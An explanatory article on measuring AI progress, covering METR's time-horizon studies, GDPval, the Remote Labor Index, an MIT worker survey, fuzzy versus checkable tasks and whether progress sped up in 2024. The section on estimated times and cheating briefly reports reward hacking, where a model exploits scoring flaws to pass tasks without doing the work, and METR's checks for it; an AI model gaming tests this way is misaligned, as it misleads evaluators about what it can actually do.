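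Attempting all 96 sampled APEX-Agents tasks once takes about 130 hours, at 1.37 hours per task. This is a small fraction of the time needed to grade a single model on GDPval. A similar baseline for Agents' Last Exam would take far longer, because the original projects took specialists days or weeks.

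## METR's harder tasks and work that no program can score

A program can check whether code gives the right result, but a software project also needs code that other people can read and maintain. In August 2025, METR compared these two standards in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on about 38% of the tasks. METR then reviewed the code by hand, as a project's maintainers would, and found that none of it was fit to accept into the project without changes.

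The solutions that passed usually did what the task asked, but they often lacked documentation or good tests of their own, or had messy formatting or poor code. METR estimated that fixing a solution would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. So a developer could have saved time by fixing work that METR counted as unfit to merge.

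Eighteen tasks are too few to show that the model never wrote mergeable code. Even if one in seven of its attempts were mergeable, a sample of 18 would have a 6% chance of containing none. The study also reflects early 2025, several generations of models ago. In 2026 METR still cited the drop in performance under human review as one reason an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs.

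Later evidence suggests a smaller gap. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's work, reports that maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, for poor quality or for breaking a project's conventions. If the same share applied to a model that passes 80% of the problems, maintainers would accept about 40% of its changes. Maintainers also often reject a person's first version, which the person then fixes and resubmits, so rejected AI code may still be close to usable.

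Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has its own benchmark, FrontierCode, which grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Clark (2026) covered an earlier version in *Import AI 461* in June, and Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The tasks differ from those in METR's 2025 study, so comparing the two results doesn't measure how fast models improved. But the results suggest that mergeable code, which METR did not find in any of its 18 tasks, is now fairly common.

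### Why test suites leave out fuzzy work

Rowan Huang, who later contributed to METR's November 2026 report, argues in *Benchmarking Real Work* that the problem affects more than code quality. Huang calls tasks fuzzier the harder they are to evaluate. The goal may be unclear, as when a manager asks for a program to be "easier to use". Or the goal may be clear but hard to check, as when an engineer must design a system that will still be easy to change in three years.

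Fuzzy tasks seldom get into benchmarks because they take a lot of work to grade. Huang thinks they make up a larger share of long software work than of short work, which would make a benchmark's long tasks an especially poor sample of real long work. Models also tend to do better when they can tell whether they have succeeded. An agent that has to make a program faster can time each version and keep the fastest, but it has no such signal when it has to choose a good design. If Huang is right, benchmarks mostly leave out the kind of long work that models do worst.

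A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 40 hours on tasks that a program can check and four hours on fuzzy ones, and METR's formula applies to both with a slope of 1. Suppose also that half of all real tasks are fuzzy. On a task that takes a person 12.6 hours, the model succeeds 76% of the time if the task is checkable and 24% of the time if it is fuzzy, for an average of 50%. Its horizon on real work is therefore 12.6 hours, but a suite of only checkable tasks would give a horizon of 40 hours.

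If the share of fuzzy tasks also rises with length, the overestimate grows as models improve, and the measured doubling time is too short. METR's earlier finding that models did worse on messier tasks fits this argument, though a program can still check the results of some messy tasks. The size of the bias is hard to estimate without knowing how much real work is fuzzy.

### Turning finished work into test tasks

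To include more fuzzy tasks, researchers need either AI judges that agree with people or a way to reduce the human effort that each grade takes. Huang proposes collecting tasks from engineers as they work:

1. Before starting a job, the engineer saves a copy of the code and a rough description of what the job should achieve.
2. The engineer does the job as usual.
3. An AI model turns this material into a specification that an agent can work from, together with conditions for an AI judge to apply.
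4. The engineer checks the AI judge or grades an agent's attempt directly.

The last step usually takes a long time because a grader has to learn the code and the problem first, but an engineer who has just finished the job already knows both. That engineer should also notice when the conditions leave out something important, as JobBench's rubric did with the corrected dataset. If the engineer records the hours worked, the benchmark will also have a human working time from someone who knows the project, unlike METR's contractors.

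The proposal has three weaknesses. A specification written after a job may give away the hardest part of it, such as the choice between two designs. Engineers may prefer solutions that look like their own. Collecting only finished jobs would leave out abandoned ones, which may be the fuzziest. The first problem seems the easiest to reduce, because the engineer can compare the final specification with the rough description from before the job.

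In Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, Burnham also wants test-makers to accept work that is hard to grade. He sees room for very long software tasks too, and asks whether AI could write a C compiler that works as well and as efficiently as those in common use. A compiler translates code into instructions a computer can run. Writing a good one is a huge job, but an agent can test its compiler on existing programs and measure their speed. Success would therefore be good evidence that AI can do long, precisely specified work, but much weaker evidence that it can do long, fuzzy work.

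### METR's longer tasks

Kinniment and colleagues published an update to METR's time horizon on 20 November 2026. The earlier task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the new suite adds tasks that should take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on The Information's coverage, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that the leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

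The new doubling time of about 110 days means the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold on METR's original trend line. This doubling time falls between the two that METR found with its January 2026 suite, one for models released since 2023 and one for models released since 2024.

It also roughly fits the last result from the old suite, 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May. Going from 16 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.3 doublings, or just under five months at the new rate, and GPT-6 Astra came out in September. The check is rough because the 16 hours was a lower bound and the two suites contain different tasks.

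If the trend continued from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, around spring 2027, well over a year earlier than on Kwa and colleagues' original trend line.

METR wants week-long tasks that nobody can easily split up. It does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one at the same time. Its example of a suitable task is fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

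### Estimated times and cheating

Timing people on such tasks is very expensive, so most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal notes. If these estimates are no more accurate than METR's earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160.

Errors in the estimated human times partly cancel out over many tasks when some estimates are too high and others too low. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%. An error that affects all the long tasks in the same way is more serious. If METR's estimates for them were four times too high, the leading models would reach a true one-week horizon about seven months (two doublings) later.

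Even a task that a program scores needs some human judgement. A model can sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring to pass without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR said that on the earlier suite it ran a model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and used language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then reviewed the flagged runs and decided whether to change the scores. The process usually took at least one to two weeks per model, although the runs alone should take about a day.

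METR also tests some models before their release. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. The main evidence was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR also relied on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

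The speedrun is real AI research, but it is scored by training time, so an agent can try an idea, see whether training got faster and try another. Despite the strong result, METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain.

### Judging evaluations and arguments

The new report also includes tasks that depend on judgement. Some are relevant to whether AI could take over AI research, which requires choosing what to study as well as running experiments. Earlier in November, METR published a heavily redacted study of Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, the study found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there.

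In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR staff scored the designs. This is demanding because a good evaluation needs an interesting question, tasks that measure what they are supposed to, and a result that would change what researchers believe. Designing evaluations is also close to METR's own work, so the graders knew what they needed.

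Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These findings seem to conflict unless the bar is lower than the standard for an evaluation that METR would use. Either way, models have improved at this task.

In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The correct rating is less obvious here, since two good philosophers may rate the same argument very differently. The result is therefore evidence that the models' ratings were worse by METR's standard, but it doesn't show that models reason badly about philosophy in general. A model could also write good arguments and still be poor at judging other people's.

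Faisal notes that there are only a few judgement tasks, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year doesn't give a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart the two levels are. A panel of METR's own staff might also value designs that fit METR's current research more than another group would. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that judgement tasks are much harder to study than verifiable ones, and especially hard to quantify. He expects that trends in performance on them will remain difficult to establish.

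Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. According to Newsroom America, he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

### Why fast feedback may matter

One likely reason for the gap is how AI companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a reward more likely. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check each attempt within seconds or minutes. It is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

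Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some support to this explanation. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar speed-up on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems, where models had no access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working without such tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so it could easily have missed a change. It also warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify.

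Models may still improve at work without quick feedback, because skills learned on checkable problems may carry over. The better evaluation designs from Opus 5.5 suggest some progress. How much carries over is still unknown, and a handful of judgement tasks is too few to measure it.

### Work inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies also have evidence from the tasks their own employees give to models. On 18 November 2026, two days before METR's report, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on these tasks than on the easier, more verifiable ones in METR's original suite. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

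The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks popular forecasts are far too high. He uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% time horizons for real work inside the companies. Faisal gives the results as 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these with the horizons that METR's tasks would imply for the same models, which he estimates from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The implied horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models and six hours for Google's, or 33 and 41 times as long. The gap is more than a hundredfold for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research.

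Part of the gap could come from whose working time the companies use. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's times are for employees who know the code, a difference that large would shrink the 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold.

An 80% horizon also depends heavily on the slope. In METR's formula, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about one hour with a slope of 1, and more than four hours with a slope of 0.5. If models sometimes fail even short jobs at OpenAI, perhaps because an employee's request was unclear, their 80% horizon could be very short even though they often complete much longer jobs.

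These explanations account less well for the growth of the gap. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Employees' knowledge of the code would shorten the internal horizon by a similar factor in both months, so it shouldn't slow the growth. Huang's argument predicts slower growth if longer jobs are fuzzier, but four months of data from one company are too little to confirm it. Employees may also have started giving the models harder work as they came to trust them more.

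## Why different suites show different trends

The slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon is one example of how trends differ between suites. The suites in this table tested many of the same models over overlapping periods, but AI can appear to be improving steadily, suddenly or hardly at all, depending on the suite.

| Suite | Grader | Human comparison | Early score | Latest score | Apparent trend |
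|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Program | Experts' estimated score | 32.4% (GPT-2) | 90.2% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | Flat since 2024 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Mostly programs | None | 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | Roughly a straight line |
| METR's tasks | Programs | Working time | 2 seconds (GPT-2, 2019) | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Doubling, lately every 3.6 months |
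| GDPval | Professionals | A professional's work on the same task | 12.5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | Steady, then fast |
| Remote Labor Index | Trained evaluators | The paid freelancer's work | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | Almost flat, then a jump |
| MIT survey, 1.5-hour tasks | Workers | The rater's idea of an average worker | About 60% (spring 2024) | Just over 70% (summer 2025) | Slow and steady |
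| APEX-Agents | AI judge | None | 24.0% (January 2026) | 82.4% (autumn 2026) | Very fast, but the test changed |
| Agents' Last Exam | Mostly programs | None | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) | Fast, but the task set changed |

Much of this disagreement could arise even if the models had improved at exactly the same rate on every kind of work.

### One steady improvement on four made-up suites

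Suppose five successive models have abilities of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so each is better than the last by the same amount. Their chance of success on a task follows the simplest curve in item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's index:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

The only difference between the four suites below is how hard their tasks are.

| Difficulty of the tasks | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
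|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 | 13% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 87% |
| All at 0 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| All at 4 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| All at −4 | 50% | 88% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

On the spread-out suite, the second model succeeds 88% of the time on the easiest task, then 50%, 12%, 2% and nearly 0% on the harder ones, for an average of 30%. Each later model scores about 20 points higher than the one before, so the chart is nearly a straight line. If every task has difficulty 0, most of the rise comes in two steps. If every task is at 4, the first three models seem to make no progress before scores rise sharply. If every task is at −4, progress seems to stop after the third model.

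MMLU now looks like the suite with every task at −4. The Remote Labor Index looks more like the suite with every task at 4, partly because its makers left out writing and other categories of work that AI could already do.

Odds are better than percentages for comparing such suites. When all the tasks in a suite are equally hard, a gain of 2 in ability multiplies the odds of success by e², or 7.4, whatever the starting score. The best OpenAI score on GDPval rose by 46 percentage points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 13 points in nine months. But the odds rose about ninefold on GDPval and about sevenfold on the Remote Labor Index, so ability may have improved by a similar amount on both.

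That match is rough. If the true first rate on the Remote Labor Index was between 1% and 5%, the later rate was about 4 to 19 times as high. The later models also had a better set-up.

The same explanation doesn't fit the MIT survey, because its success rates lie between 60% and 70%, where percentages respond strongly to ability. Yet the odds rose only about 1.5-fold a year. Perhaps the workers' ratings depend only weakly on how good the model is, because raters miss some errors and reject some good answers. In the formula, that would mean multiplying the gap between ability and difficulty by a small number such as 0.2, so a gain of 2 in ability would raise the odds 1.5-fold instead of 7.4-fold. It is also possible that models really did improve more slowly at short written answers, or that most of the improvement came after August 2025, when the survey's newest models came out.

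### How a flat curve produces a fast doubling time

By another measure, the MIT survey shows the fastest progress. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task leading models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

The 2.7 months follow from two numbers in their equation for leading models. Each tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.308, and each year of progress raises them by 0.411. A model released a year later can therefore take on tasks 0.411/0.308, or 1.33, powers of ten longer before its success rate falls back to the old level. A doubling is only 0.301 of a power of ten, since log₁₀ 2 = 0.301. So

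doubling time in years = 0.301 × |slope| / yearly gain in log-odds

which gives 0.301 × 0.308/0.411 = 0.226 years, or 2.7 months.

The doubling time depends as much on the slope as on the yearly gain. With the slope of −1.08 that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data, the same yearly gain would give a doubling time of about nine and a half months. The survey's slope for all 41 models, −0.27, and a doubling time of 2.7 months imply a gain of about 0.36 a year. With METR's slope, that gain would give a doubling time of about 11 months. In every version of the calculation, a success rate of 60% rises to a little under 70% after a year. That improvement is useful, but smaller than most people would expect from a doubling time of 2.7 months.

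The horizons themselves are no more useful. For a leading model released in August 2025, the MIT equation gives an 80% horizon of two and a half minutes and a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours. The latter is nearly eight months of full-time work, far longer than any task in the survey.

The survey's stricter pass marks lead to the same contradiction. The doubling time is 2.4 months for work as good as an average worker's and 1.6 months for better work, so progress seems fastest on the best work. But the failure rate takes longest to halve on that work, between 3.2 and 4.5 years, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years for work that is barely good enough. Mertens and colleagues warn that an almost flat curve could give an extremely short doubling time even if automation barely increases, and they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

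In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng excluded a benchmark from their main analysis if most models' log-odds of success fell by less than 0.25 each time the task length doubled. On METR's own suite they fall by about 0.6. In the MIT survey they fall by 0.27 per tenfold increase in length, which is only about 0.08 per doubling, so by METR's rule the survey should be left out of a time-horizon analysis.

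Each time METR's horizon doubles, the log-odds of success on any fixed task rise by about 0.6. A doubling every seven months therefore adds about 1.0 to the log-odds each year, and a doubling every 131 days adds about 1.7. Measured by log-odds, models improved between two and a half and four times as fast on METR's tasks as on MIT's, even though the MIT doubling time is shorter.

### Pass marks and long chains of steps

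A pass mark can make gradual improvement look like a jump. Some researchers argued in 2022 that abilities appear abruptly as models get larger and are hard to predict from smaller models. Mertens and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, say such jumps may partly come from scoring that uses thresholds or responds unevenly to improvement.

Two accurate tests of the same models can show different trends. Suppose a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and five models get 92%, 96%, 98%, 99% and 99.5% of steps right, each making half as many errors as the one before. On a test that gives points for each step, scores would rise only from 92% to 99.5%, and the benchmark would look nearly saturated. If the test gave credit only for completing the whole task, the scores would be 2%, 13%, 36%, 61% and 78%.

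Agents' Last Exam, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index score each task all-or-nothing. An agent could improve at these tasks for a year with little change in its scores, then pass many of them at once.

Long chains of steps may also be why METR's curve is steep. If an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human working time, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon would then be 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to the roughly 15 that METR reported. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that a constant chance of failure leads to an exponential curve, which differs in shape from the one METR fits.

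Longer tasks don't always have more steps. Kwa and Cheng looked at benchmarks that ask questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos of under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. They suspect the decline is small because a question about a long video often takes no more steps to answer than a question about a short one.

A jump caused by a pass mark can still matter a great deal in practice. A client can't use a 3D model that won't open, even if it is much closer to working than last year's. Lewis (2026) gives two extreme examples in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. An autopilot may be useless until it has eliminated the last fraction of a percent of its errors, while a system that makes scientific breakthroughs could transform the world even if it fails at almost everything it tries. An all-or-nothing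 score suits the autopilot, but it is a poor guide to how fast the underlying skill is improving or when the next jump will come.

### Equal multiples of human time

METR's scale has natural units, but a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. In METR's formula, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing difficulty to follow any curve that never falls as human time increases. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from which models passed it.

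The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that flat stretch, whether a task takes a person 5 minutes or 25 does little to predict whether a model will fail it. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

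Nguyen and Fithian checked their estimates by repeatedly fitting the curve to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. On average, their predictions were better than those from a straight-line version of METR's formula on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The new estimates put some of those models' horizons outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same curves.

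Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it back into human time. After rescaling, the ability estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its task suite, even where it is a poor record of how long the tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

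The flat stretch is a reason for caution about the longer tasks that METR has since added. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising evenly beyond the 30 hours that the old suite covered. If difficulty levelled off between one week and one month, a small gain in ability would let a model handle tasks across that whole range, and progress on the chart would look explosive. If difficulty rose steeply there, progress would appear to stall even while models kept improving. The human times for most of the new tasks are estimates, which would make either pattern harder to recognise.

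### Horizons in other kinds of work

Kwa and Cheng's July 2025 comparison across domains is the broadest attempt to find out whether METR's trend is specific to software. They collected published results from nine benchmarks and separate data on Tesla's self-driving system, estimated how long people need for the tasks, and calculated time horizons.

| Kind of task | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
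|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and software | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Link with length too weak | – |

METR's suite was in the middle of the first group, so its trend was not an outlier. METR did not find progress that was clearly slower than exponential in any domain. Models that operated a computer through its screen or web pages were about two years behind but improved at a similar rate. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain that gap, since 75% of failures on one of those benchmarks were traced to them. A model could reason well enough to complete a long office task and still fail it because of a misplaced click.

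The horizons are less reliable than METR's original ones. For many benchmarks, Kwa and Cheng had only an overall score, which was not enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. They therefore assumed METR's usual slope of 0.6 per doubling and found the horizon that would produce the score. They could check this assumption on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with results for each level of difficulty. Its true slope was well above 0.6, so assuming 0.6 exaggerated how fast the horizon had grown, as the doubling-time formula predicts.

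Many of the human times are rough, too. For a mock version of the AIME competition, Kwa and Cheng assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. For another mathematics benchmark, Kwa timed himself on some of the questions.

The choice of domains probably makes progress look more uniform than it is. Researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills they expect to improve soon, and companies can easily train models on tasks that are cheap to run and score. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that hardly appear in any of these tests. Kwa and Cheng expect horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

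A task's price is a poor substitute for its length. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to what the jobs paid. Cheap projects were among the early successes on the Remote Labor Index, but that doesn't establish that models generally succeed at cheap jobs before expensive ones.

### The Y-axis problem

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizon curves upward more and more steeply. Both can still reflect the same progress. When the index launched, each doubling of the horizon corresponded to 5 index points. At that ratio, a rise of 14 points a year equals 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, compared with METR's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023.

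Whether AI is improving steadily or exponentially depends on which quantity is plotted. Lewis argues that no existing measure is right for that purpose. To say that progress has sped up, or that one model was a bigger step than another, we need a scale on which each unit is always the same amount of improvement, as a degree is on a thermometer. Benchmark scores can usually rank models, but they don't provide such a scale. A pupil who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets four, but the scores don't mean that the first pupil is 50% better.

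How two upgrades of OpenAI's models compare in size depends heavily on the measure. On Ho and colleagues' original index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In minutes of time horizon, it was about 30 times as large, according to Lewis. Many people who used the models found the step to GPT-5 smaller than the earlier one.

The best reply to Lewis is that human working time has a true zero and real multiples. A ten-hour task takes twice as long as a five-hour one, and employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis accepts that being able to do tasks twice as long is a reasonable, if loose, stand-in for being twice as productive, but objects to treating it as twice the capability. METR estimated a task length of 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 293 for Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to task length, this one upgrade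 would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suggests that the curve is exponential because the time a person needs grows by multiples as problems get harder for them. A child may need weeks with a textbook for something that a mathematics student does in minutes, yet few would say that the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. If human time does grow this way, steady improvement in AI would look exponential when measured in human hours. Productivity has not closely followed the time horizon. While the horizon rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from about 20% slower with AI to 20% faster, though the second figure has many caveats.

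A suite can measure the share of work AI can do, rather than its ability. If the tasks were a representative sample of what accountants do, weighted by working time, a rise from 40% to 50% would mean that AI could do another tenth of the work, as would a rise from 70% to 80%. This is the most convincing approach for anyone interested in jobs, because a share of work has a clear meaning whatever "capability" is.

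No existing suite quite does this. GDPval is probably closest, but it leaves out work that isn't digital, counts all its tasks equally, and reports graders' preferences instead of the share of work AI can do. The last tenth of that work that AI masters may also be worth far more than the first tenth.

**Combining many benchmarks.** Averaging many benchmarks might cancel the distortions of individual tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index ranks models fairly consistently. But the size of the gaps between models depends on the assumed link between ability and score. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, fitted the data as well as the usual S-shaped curve, so we can't tell from the data which spacing is right. Lewis concedes that most such choices would barely change the overall picture.

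The choice of benchmarks matters more. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee split the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. Adding several hard programming benchmarks to the index could therefore change which model leads. Averaging also can't remove a bias that most benchmarks share, such as the overrepresentation of tasks that programs can score.

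Lewis would rather track concrete effects such as revenue, employment or the number of cyberattacks. These have clear units, but they lag behind the technology and depend on many other things. One commenter noted that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, the company would earn as much as the rest of the world economy produces within about three years.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The most important practical use of these charts is detecting a change of pace. On METR's January 2026 suite, the horizon doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. The Epoch Capabilities Index also bends upward in 2024. The two measures use different tasks and methods and seem to confirm each other. The change came at about the time reasoning models appeared.

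Lewis suspects that both bends may come from the tests. METR's suite combines tasks that take a few seconds with much longer ones. Because a longer task resembles a chain of short ones that must all succeed, models that improved at a constant rate would seem to improve faster as they moved from the short tasks to the long ones. This would also explain why METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 falls when researchers change its failures on very short tasks to successes, since a single curve is fitted to two sets of tasks with different slopes.

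The bend in the Epoch index may come from a change in its benchmarks. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the new reasoning models are strongest. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 or later had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The index may therefore have begun to measure something closer to what companies were training for. If so, both charts bend because researchers began testing reasoning models on reasoning tasks.

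Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, which fits this account because that benchmark stayed the same throughout. The result fits Epoch AI's own explanation, based on what companies trained for, equally well. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Benchmarks could have become better at separating models while the models really did start improving faster.

Three other pieces of evidence suggest that the speed-up on METR's tasks is at least partly real.

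- GPT-4 already had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023, well beyond the 30-second tasks. METR's doubling time was still shorter for models since 2024 (89 days) than for models since 2023 (131 days). The join between short and long tasks is a less natural explanation for a change among models that had mostly passed it.
- Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of every task from the results, and their abilities still followed METR's horizons almost exactly. An unlucky cluster of equally hard tasks therefore can't explain much of the trend. But they gave all tasks the same slope, so their analysis doesn't answer Lewis's main objection.
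- Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast in January 2026, before the results were in. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster growth and predicted 24 hours, with 40 hours as a high estimate. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week, though on METR's newer suite.

The two charts are still far from independent, because they cover many of the same models from the same few companies and both depend mostly on tasks that a program can check. Their agreement is good evidence that models began to improve faster at coding, mathematics and similar work, but it adds little about work that needs a human judge.

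None of the broad suites has results from before 2024 on a comparable scale, so they can't fill that gap. GDPval does show progress speeding up, but later. The odds that graders would rate work by OpenAI's models at least as good as a professional's rose about 4.5-fold in the 15 months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, then ninefold in the next eight months, perhaps partly because of targeted training.

METR's November study of Anthropic, summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also points to a later speed-up. Capabilities at the company were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. The evidence included progress on the Epoch index. Saying that the rate of this progress doubled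 assumes that a point on the index means as much at 170 as at 150, an assumption Lewis rejects.

METR's time horizon doesn't clearly show this second change. The doubling time of about 3.6 months on the new suite is no shorter than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) on the old one, though the tasks are different and the horizon covers every company's models. Outsiders also can't check most of the case for a speed-up at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.
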